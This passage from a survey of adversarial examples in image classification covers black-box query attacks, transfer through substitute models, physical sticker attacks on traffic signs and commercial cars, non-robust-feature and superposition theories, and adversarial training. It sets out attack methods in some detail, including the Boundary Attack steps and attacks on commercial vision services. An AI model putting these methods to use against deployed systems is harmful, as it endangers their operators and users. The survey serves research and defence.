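Many services reveal less than the full list of scores. If the attacker sees only the top label and its score, the target label usually isn't visible at the start. Ilyas and colleagues' attack therefore starts from an image of the target class and gradually blends in the original image, keeping the target label on top. If the attacker sees the top label without its score, the attack adds random noise to many copies of the image and uses the share that keep the target label in place of the score. Ilyas and colleagues tested all three cases on Inception v3, with random target labels and an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

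| What the attacker sees | Success rate, by image | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The first two rows cover 1,000 images each and the last covers 100. Ilyas and colleagues cite a price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries at Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. At that rate, the median attack costs about $28 if the attacker sees all the scores and about $6,500 if the attacker sees only the label. They also carried out a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this attack took about 20,000 queries for one image.

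An attacker can also skip the gradient estimate. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes a search in which the attacker picks a direction at random from a fixed set, tries adding and subtracting it, keeps the change if it lowers the score of the correct label, and repeats. The attack took fewer than 20 lines of code and also worked on Google's service. Later attacks needed still fewer queries. *Back in Black* (2021) describes one that nearly always succeeded within 1,200 queries on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although it was untargeted, which is an easier task than the attacks in the table faced.

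Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack uses only labels and works in the opposite direction from most attacks. It starts with an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise, and brings it closer to the original:

1. Move the image a short random distance sideways, without changing its distance from the original.
2. If the label is still wrong, move a little towards the original.
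3. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong, and repeat.

The attack moves the image randomly along the boundary between the correct label and the others. It adjusts the size of its sideways steps so that about half of them keep the wrong label, the rate expected if the boundary were flat at that scale.

On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, the Boundary Attack's typical change was about a third smaller than that of the Carlini-Wagner attack. It needed about 1.2 million queries per image to finish, while Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 gradient computations. Far fewer queries are enough for an almost invisible change. Distillation barely slowed it, because it never uses the gradient that distillation hides. Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognisers were harder to fool. Most of the changes they required were at least 100 times larger than those for the ImageNet networks, and some left slightly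 noticeable noise. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions without locating the boundary exactly along either.

### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker who cannot make thousands of queries to the target model can attack a substitute and hope that the result transfers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using 100 images and five ImageNet networks. Untargeted examples made for one network fooled another between 61% and 95% of the time. Three of the networks were ResNets, but examples did not consistently transfer better among them than to the other two.

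These rates depend on large changes. The average change (root mean square) was about 23 of the 255 steps in a pixel's value, while a budget of 8/255 allows at most 8. With changes below 2 steps, the examples still fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

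Liu and colleagues found that targeted examples made for a single network almost never transferred with their target label. An untargeted example transfers if the second network gives it any of the 999 incorrect ImageNet labels, whereas a targeted example must receive the same target label from both networks. The gradients of different networks were nearly at right angles to each other, so a change that efficiently moves an image toward "goldfish" in one network may not do so in another. The boundaries around the correct label were much more similar across networks, which helps explain why untargeted examples transfer.

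Targeted examples transfer much more often when attackers make each one against several networks at once. An example that fools all of them is less likely to rely on a peculiarity of any one. Liu and colleagues used this method, and a large proportion of their targeted examples transferred. Some fooled Clarifai's service, although the researchers knew neither its model nor its training data and it used different labels.

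The attacker may also use the target to train the substitute. Liu and colleagues describe work by Papernot and colleagues, who generated artificial inputs, had the target service label them, and trained a substitute on those labels. Attacks on the substitute also worked against services run by Amazon, Google and MetaMind.

### Patches, printed signs and changing views

Attackers can make a perturbation transfer to other networks by searching for one that fools several networks at once. If they instead average the loss over many images, they get a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a network on most images it is added to. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such patterns for every network they studied, and the patterns also transferred between networks.

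For an object in front of a camera, the attacker averages over viewing conditions. Athalye and colleagues used this method, called expectation over transformation, to make 3D-printed objects that networks misclassify. The attacker chooses δ to minimise

E_T[L(θ, T(x + δ), t)],

where T is a random change of view, such as a rotation, a different distance or dimmer light, and E_T is the average over such changes. At each step, the attacker draws several views, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average. The same trick works against defences that add randomness inside the network. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step when they tested those.

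Attacks on real objects also can't rely on changing pixel values by only one or two steps, because the printer and the camera would lose such small changes. Physical attacks therefore usually allow large changes but confine them to a small area, such as a printed patch. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a sticker with a pattern of dots on the camera itself, so the attacker never has to touch the object.

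The best-known physical attack is on a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) designed black and white stickers that look like graffiti. They averaged the loss over real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles, and over copies cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. A mask confined the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, and a penalty discouraged colours a printer could not reproduce.

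Their classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in still photographs from all 15 positions. In many of these photographs the margin was small, with confidences such as 37% for the speed limit and 31% for "stop". They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, and the classifier produced the same label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Stickers arranged as words worked in two thirds of the still photographs.

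Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier and used its parameters to design the stickers. They also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With rougher cropping, the classifier gave the target label for about 70% of images and got 90% wrong overall. A car must first use a detector to find the sign in the scene, and Lu and colleagues found that the detectors of the time still recognised the altered signs. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted the attack to fool the YOLO detector.

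### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, using altered speed-limit signs. A broader test suggests that such successes are uncommon. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested stickers meant to hide signs from four recent car models by leading brands. They rebuilt three published attacks, including one by Eykholt and colleagues, and designed each one using two substitute detectors because the cars' own software was secret.

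Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute. The car recognised the sign on all three test drives in 28 of them and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6.67% of cases, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the original transfer rates for those two attacks were 18.9% and 46.1%. A commercial system can thus be more vulnerable than a research model, but an attack that works on one car will probably fail on another.

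Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason is what they call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to each of four parked cars for one second, hid it, waited up to a minute, and drove on. Three of the cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments would hide the sign on only 35% of drives. Making a car detect a sign that isn't there becomes easier, because one false detection is enough. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for memorisation, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% or so to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

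Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that failed twice had it. The attacks' poor transfer to the cars' unknown detectors probably matters at least as much.

Wang and colleagues ran the tests at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands.

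### What real attackers use

Few criminals seem to need this mathematics. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, who drew on industry and academic experience in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", could not identify any real attacker who had computed gradients to evade a system. The cropped and blurred phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe fit this pattern.

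*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the lack of concrete evidence for such attacks on systems that detect network intruders. Outsiders normally cannot see these systems' parameters or query them, and the measurements the systems use depend on each other, so an attacker cannot change them freely. Simple changes made blindly are more practical. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best, a search much like Square Attack.

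Lists of real-world incidents can make gradient attacks look more common than they are. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some of these cases, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

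The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that attacks using substitute models are rare than that attacks using queries are rare. Thousands of nearly identical queries leave a record with the service. An attacker who computes gradients on a substitute leaves no such record, and if the attack works, the victim may see only an ordinary mistake.

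## What networks learn that makes them fragile

Geometry can explain why some directions in image space change a network's answer so easily, but not whether those directions relate to what the picture shows or are accidents of training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of these directions carry information about the label. On this account, networks learn faint patterns that people don't notice, and an attack works by reversing those patterns.

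### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, with an average of zero over the data. A feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst change allowed within the budget:

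E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, and the loss does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both useful and easy to reverse. Suppose that a fixed pattern, too faint for a person to see, makes half of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 cat picture 0.01 brighter on average and the other half 0.01 darker, and that dog pictures have the opposite pattern. Adding the values that are brighter in cats and subtracting the others gives about +31 for cats and −31 for dogs. If the rest of the picture adds a random error with a typical size of 14, the sign of the total identifies the animal about 99% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move each value by 0.031, which is still too little for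 a person to see but is three times the strength of the pattern. This takes a cat's total to about −66.

### Training on the wrong labels

To test whether real attacks work like this, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and attacked every image in its training set. Each attack altered the image to make the network predict a chosen label, within an L2 limit of 0.5, which is about two of the 255 steps per colour value. They then replaced the image's true label with the chosen one. To a person, almost every image in the new training set looks mislabelled, such as a dog marked "ship". They trained a second network from scratch on this set and tested it on clean images with the correct labels.

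With randomly chosen targets, the second network classified 63.3% of the clean images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The visible content of the training pictures had no relation to their new labels, so the network must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photos.

In this version of the experiment, a network might still learn from robust features. Because the targets are random, a robust feature such as the shape of an ear starts out unrelated to the new labels, but the attack can strengthen it very slightly in the target's favour. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88%.

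A second version of the experiment closes the loophole. Ilyas and colleagues moved every label one place along the list of classes, so that all cats became "deer" and all dogs became "frog". The visible animal now predicted the new label, so a network that learned from ears and tails would call a clean cat a deer. The network they trained instead gave the true label for 43.7% of clean images and the shifted label for 16.2%. When they repeated the procedure with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network, one trained on attacks so that it resists them, the result reversed. The new network gave the true label for 5.8% of clean images and the shifted label for 65.5%.

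Results were stronger on larger photographs. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with shifted ones.

This is hard to reconcile with the view, suggested by Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries, that adversarial examples come only from overfitting. If the attacked directions contained only quirks of one training set, a network that learned from them would do no better than chance on new images.

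### Removing the fragile patterns

If non-robust features cause the weakness, then removing them from the data should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody can list these features, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image x, they started from another image, picked at random, and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last internal layer produced nearly the same output for it as for x. They then gave the adjusted image x's label. This image contains the features of x that the robust network uses, while anything left over from the starting image is unrelated to the label.

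They also built a control set the same way, but with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images without an attack and under PGD attacks with two L2 budgets.

| Training images | Training method | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Rebuilt with ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
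| Rebuilt with robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The third row shows that changing only the training data can make a network considerably more robust, though still much less so than the network in the fourth row. At the larger budget, the network trained on the rebuilt images had less than a third of the robust network's resistance.

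In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated this test with AutoAttack, the stronger standard attack. Robust accuracy was about 19% for an L2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original figure, and about 12% for an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The L2 figure ranged from 8% when the training pictures were not varied to 21% with random flips, crops and colour changes. They concluded that fragile data is only part of the cause and that the networks or their training must also contribute.

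### Adversarial examples that are just bugs

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples do not exploit real features, although the title of the earlier 2019 paper suggests that they all do. Nakkiran searched for a perturbation that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starts, still give the right answer. A pattern that really predicts the label should affect all eleven networks, so this search steers away from such patterns.

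These perturbations were as easy to find as ordinary ones. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, they fooled the original network 98.6% of the time, but a newly trained network predicted the same target label for 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples. Nakkiran then ran the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of perturbation. A network trained on the new kind gave the true label for 2.5% of clean images and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned from the visible animals and nothing from the perturbations.

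The network trained on ordinary PGD examples in the same comparison also learned less from them than in the original experiment. It gave the true label for 23.7% of clean images and the shifted label for 40.4%. The first figure is still far above zero, but which kind of feature a network relies on more evidently depends on the attack's budget and other details.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. Every image is all black or all white apart from a little noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including most of the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so in this case the fragility came entirely from memorising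 the wrong labels.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team accepted these results and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit features that help on clean images. They pointed out that the examples that didn't transfer were also the ones from which networks learned nothing. Similarly, they had found that, among five network designs, those that learned most from the attacked images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction between bugs and useful features, and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for blind spots specific to one set of weights.

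### Whether the patterns are useful for anything else

Li and colleagues raised a different objection, that a feature can predict a label without being truly useful. A backdoor trigger, for example, predicts a label well, but only because somebody put it there. They argued that a truly useful feature should help under many ways of training, so they tried three that use no labels. One trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair, another to fill in hidden patches, and the third to remove added noise. They trained networks in each way on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned.

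Each dataset's score was the accuracy it gave divided by the accuracy from the original images, using the worst result across the three methods and ordinary training. The robust dataset scored 0.791 and the non-robust one 0.307. In the original experiment, which used only ordinary training, the two were almost equally useful, at 0.854 and 0.823. Adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

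This weakens the idea that non-robust features are simply there in the data for any learner to find, but it does not overturn the wrong-label experiment, in which the perturbations did help a network classify clean images. Part of the gap arises because Li and colleagues extracted the non-robust dataset from a network trained with labels. When they extracted non-robust features from a network trained on matching pairs, a new network trained the same way reached 60% accuracy, while one trained with labels reached 19%. Each training method seems to have its own fragile features, which would mean that these features depend on both the data and the training.

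### Storing more features than there is room for

The experiments on non-robust features concern what a network learns from its data, whereas superposition is a way for the network to store what it has learned. Many researchers who study the insides of networks think of a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the network can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly.

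The overlap of two directions is their dot product when each has length 1. It is 0 at right angles and 1 when the directions are the same. If aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction, then a network that reads off feature j gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i.

The sum is interference, a false signal from features that have nothing to do with j.

If a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap between their directions is at least about 0.2, however the network arranges them. Suppose one feature is absent from the input and overlaps by 0.2 with each of the other 99. If an ordinary input contains three of those at a strength of 0.5, they add at most 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 to the absent feature's reading. The network can learn to subtract 0.3 from the reading and treat negative results as zero.

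An attacker instead raises all 99 other features by 0.05 each. Each change adds only 0.01 to the reading, but together they add 0.99. After the network subtracts 0.3, it registers the absent feature at a strength of 0.69. The attack has an L2 size of only 0.05 × √99, or about 0.5. Changes with random signs would mostly cancel out, as with pixels in a linear classifier, though here the small terms come from overlaps between stored features.

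### Changing superposition and robustness in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic suggested in 2022 that this interference might help explain adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the idea in the same kind of toy model. The model compresses a list of 100 features into 20 numbers and is trained to rebuild the list from them, so the researchers know exactly what the features are and how much their directions overlap.

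They controlled superposition by varying how often features appear. When every feature is present in every input, the model does best to store a few well and drop the others. When each is present only 10% of the time, interference is rarer and the model stores many more. They trained 30 models across this range and attacked each by changing inputs by up to 10% of the average input size. The more features a model stored per dimension, the more its error grew under attack. The trend had one dip, where models stored features in pairs that point in exactly opposite directions.

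They then tested the reverse direction by training the same models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. For the same data, the models became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap in the ordinary model was about twice that in the robust one.

The evidence from a real image classifier, the ImageNet network ResNet18, is indirect, and it shows only how superposition changes with robustness, not how robustness changes with superposition. Nobody knows how to turn superposition up or down in such a network, so Gorton and Lewis compared versions that other researchers had already trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody can measure superposition in it directly either, so as a stand-in they trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time.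 The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust versions, as expected if those versions have less superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation for the smaller errors, but activity in the robust versions may vary in fewer ways, which would make it easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap. They also found that PGD attacks raised the number of active autoencoder features in the last stage from 126 to 351 per image. Interference would have this effect, but so might any input unlike the autoencoder's training data.

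### Sufficient but not necessary

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, moved from rebuilding a list to classification. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most total evidence. They can therefore recalculate the true class after an attack and check that the network has made a mistake. The network must compress the evidence for k classes into m dimensions.

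The best attack on this network has an exact formula. To push the answer from class j to class k, the attacker changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and w_k − w_j, where w_k and w_j are the directions the network uses to read off the two classes. PGD, which does not use this formula, found nearly the same perturbations. Their cosine similarity to the formula's perturbations was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random perturbations score 0.

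Robustness fell sharply as more classes shared the same number of dimensions. With two dimensions, robust accuracy was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no true adversarial examples, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one.

The toy model also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When features in the data tended to appear together in a fixed pattern, networks trained from different random starts arranged their directions in almost the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred between them. When the features were unrelated, the arrangements differed between networks and only 5% of attacks transferred.

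Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, they could predict the side effects of an attack from the overlaps in that layer. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for instance, also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

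However, widening the layer hardly made the classifiers more robust. Going from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised accuracy on clean images from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under a small attack, with a budget of 2/255, rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the wide network still got only about 15% right under attack, compared with 20% for the narrow one. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that a lack of capacity is not the only cause of vulnerability. It also means that overlap in the final layer shapes the attack but is not the main reason it succeeds. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, and in these networks that weakness may lie in earlier layers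 or have another cause altogether.

### Whether the two accounts compete

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to join the two explanations. The experiment used the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplied 30 features by 6.0 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. Elimadi treated the weak features as non-robust because a small attack can swamp them. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained model dropped the 70 weak features and no others. An ordinarily trained model kept all 100 at the two highest levels. Elimadi argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

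The experiment's design makes this striking match likely. At these levels of sparsity, an attack 10% of the input's size has a magnitude of about 1, while no weak feature can exceed 0.2. A model trained under that attack therefore has little to gain from trying to reconstruct the weak features. The model also has no labels to predict, so its weak features don't meet the original definition of non-robust features, which requires that they help with classification. Elimadi acknowledges that the weak features only approximate non-robust ones and that the result needs testing in real networks.

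These toy models show that a mechanism can work and let researchers change one thing at a time, but they cannot show how much of a large network's fragility comes from that mechanism. A toy model has one or two layers and features that the researcher chose, whereas a large network has dozens of layers and features that nobody has fully listed. Results from toy models may not hold in larger networks. In the image classifiers with a widened final layer, removing most of the overlap did not have the effect it had in the toy task.

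The two accounts mostly address different questions, and both can be true. A network may learn faint patterns because they predict labels, then store them along overlapping directions that make them easier to disturb. Gorton and Lewis offer a superposition explanation of the wrong-label experiment, in which a perturbation is a mixture of many real features that happen to interfere with the target. A network trained on such mixtures could learn something about the real features, in which case the experiment would not distinguish between the two accounts.

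The two explanations make different predictions about a network with enough room to store every feature at right angles. Such a network should be robust if superposition is the main cause of fragility, but still fragile if non-robust features are, because the faint patterns would still help it classify ordinary images. Nobody can yet build that network for real photographs. Superposition may more easily explain Nakkiran's bugs, since an attack that exploits one network's own arrangement of directions should fail on another network, as it did in the toy task with unrelated features. The experiments so far have not tested this conjecture.

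### Whether people respond to the same perturbations

If perturbations contain patterns that also appear in real cats and dogs, human vision might register them too. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They made perturbations that fooled several networks at once, using large changes of up to 32 of the 255 steps in pixel values. They then showed the pictures for less than a tenth of a second to people who had to choose between two classes, such as "spider" and "snake". When the picture showed neither, people still chose the class that the perturbation aimed at more often than the alternative. When it did show one of the two, an upside-down perturbation reduced accuracy much less than an upright one, so the effect did not come just from added noise.

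In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture, such as a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither copy looked like a cat, but people picked the one that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the attack changed no pixel value by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

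These were small biases in forced choices. Someone who picks one picture of a vase as slightly more cat-like still sees a vase, while a network may classify it as a cat with high confidence. The results are therefore consistent with the usual definition of an adversarial example, even though the perturbations slightly affect people's judgement. They also count against the idea that all perturbations are arbitrary accidents of one network, since such accidents would not be expected to push people towards the same class. The results do not prove that people use non-robust features. The perturbations may also contain faint traces of robust features, such as edges or textures, as Goh found in the attacked training images, and people may be responding to those.

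## Training on adversarial examples, and what it costs

Adversarial training means attacking a network while it is still learning and training it on the results. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with one-step attacks, but nearly all later work builds on the version by Mądry and colleagues. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that give a small average loss on the training images. They replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

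min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. If the overall value were close to zero, almost no image would have a perturbation within the budget that fooled the network. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to approximate the inner maximum. Their training loop has four steps:

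1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget and run PGD from there, with the parameters held fixed. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the attacked images and their correct labels.
4. Shift the parameters to lower that loss, then start again with the next batch.

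Changing the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst, but step 3 does not account for this. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

Generating the attacks takes most of the computation in adversarial training. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, each of which computes the network's output once. Each PGD step takes about two, so seven PGD steps plus an ordinary update take about 17, nearly six times the usual amount. Recent work mostly uses ten PGD steps and a loss called TRADES, which adds a penalty when the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of an image differ. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law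 and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) count 27 forward passes for this version, or nine times the usual amount.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of them correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Small networks that learned to classify images accurately when trained on clean ones gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. Size made a large difference because the boundary between two classes has to be more complicated if it must also stay some distance from every image.

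### From 44% to 75% on CIFAR-10

RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' network at 44.0% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. An ordinary network scores zero. The highest figure that no later attack has lowered appears to be 74.97%, from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, February 2026) reported 72.0% with a smaller network.

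An add-on called MeanSparse raised the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network from 73.7% to 75.3%. An attack adapted to the add-on then lowered the score to 73.1%, slightly below the network's score without the add-on. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 robust networks, still lists the uncorrected 75.3%.

Between 2018 and 2026, researchers changed the training method, the size of the networks and the number of training images, often all at once. In each comparison below, mainly one of these differs. WideResNets are a family of convolutional networks, and the two numbers in each name give the depth and width.

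| What changed | What stayed the same | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2018 to 2026 | WideResNet-34-10, the original 50,000 photographs | 44.0% to 57.7% |
| Network, from PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated images | 58.5% to 66.1% |
| Generated images, from 1 million to 20 million | WideResNet-28-10, same method | 63.4% to 67.3% |
| Training length, from 2,000 to 6,000 passes | Smaller vision transformer, same images | 71.3% to 72.5% |

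Most of the gain from better methods came early. TRADES reached 53.1% in 2019, and a method that also perturbs the network's parameters during training reached 56.2% in 2020. The 57.7% in the table is from Huang and colleagues, who trained the classifier to imitate the internal activity of a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures.

Since 2020, generated images have helped more than new training methods. Huang and colleagues list a basic adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 at 55.3%, while a slightly shallower network trained with a million generated images scored 63.4%. The diffusion model that made those images was trained only on CIFAR-10's training photographs. Going from 1 million to 20 million images also involved six times as much training, so the gain of about four points in the table isn't due to the images alone.

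Wu and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger version of a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. After 2,000 passes, each with as many images as the original training set, the larger version scored only 0.9 points higher. Training it five times as long added another 2.8 points. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, their best robust accuracy was 44.1%.

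### A forecast of where the gains stop

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more computation could take this approach. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack to the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. For a perfect image generator, they estimated that α is 0.24, β is 0.23 and E is 0.48. Another fit converts loss to accuracy, as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, and at a loss of 0.48 this gives about 90%. With the best generators they had, E was about 0.56, which corresponds to a limit of about 84%.

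Because the exponents are small, halving the first two terms takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many images, and so over 350 times the computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024.

Later results allow a partial check of the formula. For a network with 300 million parameters and 500 million images from the best generator, it predicts an accuracy of about 73% under a 40-step PGD attack. AutoAttack usually lowers this by about one point. Wu and colleagues' larger transformer is of similar size and was trained on about as many images, counting repeats. It reached 75.0% under AutoAttack, two or three points above the prediction. This is not very surprising, because the formula describes WideResNets and Bartoldson and colleagues expected better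 designs to help. The limit of 90% is still untested, since the best network is 15 points below it.

Part of that gap may come from the test itself. AutoAttack fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these and got about 64% right on average. If people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the forecast limit. The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because the object had become unrecognisable or looked like something from another class, so these aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

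The two figures are both about 90%, which is only weak evidence that they have the same cause. Only three people took part, and they mislabelled some images before the attack. The attacks were also aimed at the network, so they do not show how well people would withstand attacks aimed at them.

### Learning the training attacks too well

Networks can overfit during adversarial training even when their accuracy on clean images hardly changes, a problem known as robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Its robust accuracy under a 40-step attack peaked at 45.9% and had fallen to 39.5% by the end of training, while its clean accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 83.2%. Developers can keep the version from the peak, but they must test for robustness during training to find it. More training images also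 help, which is one reason generated images have been so useful.

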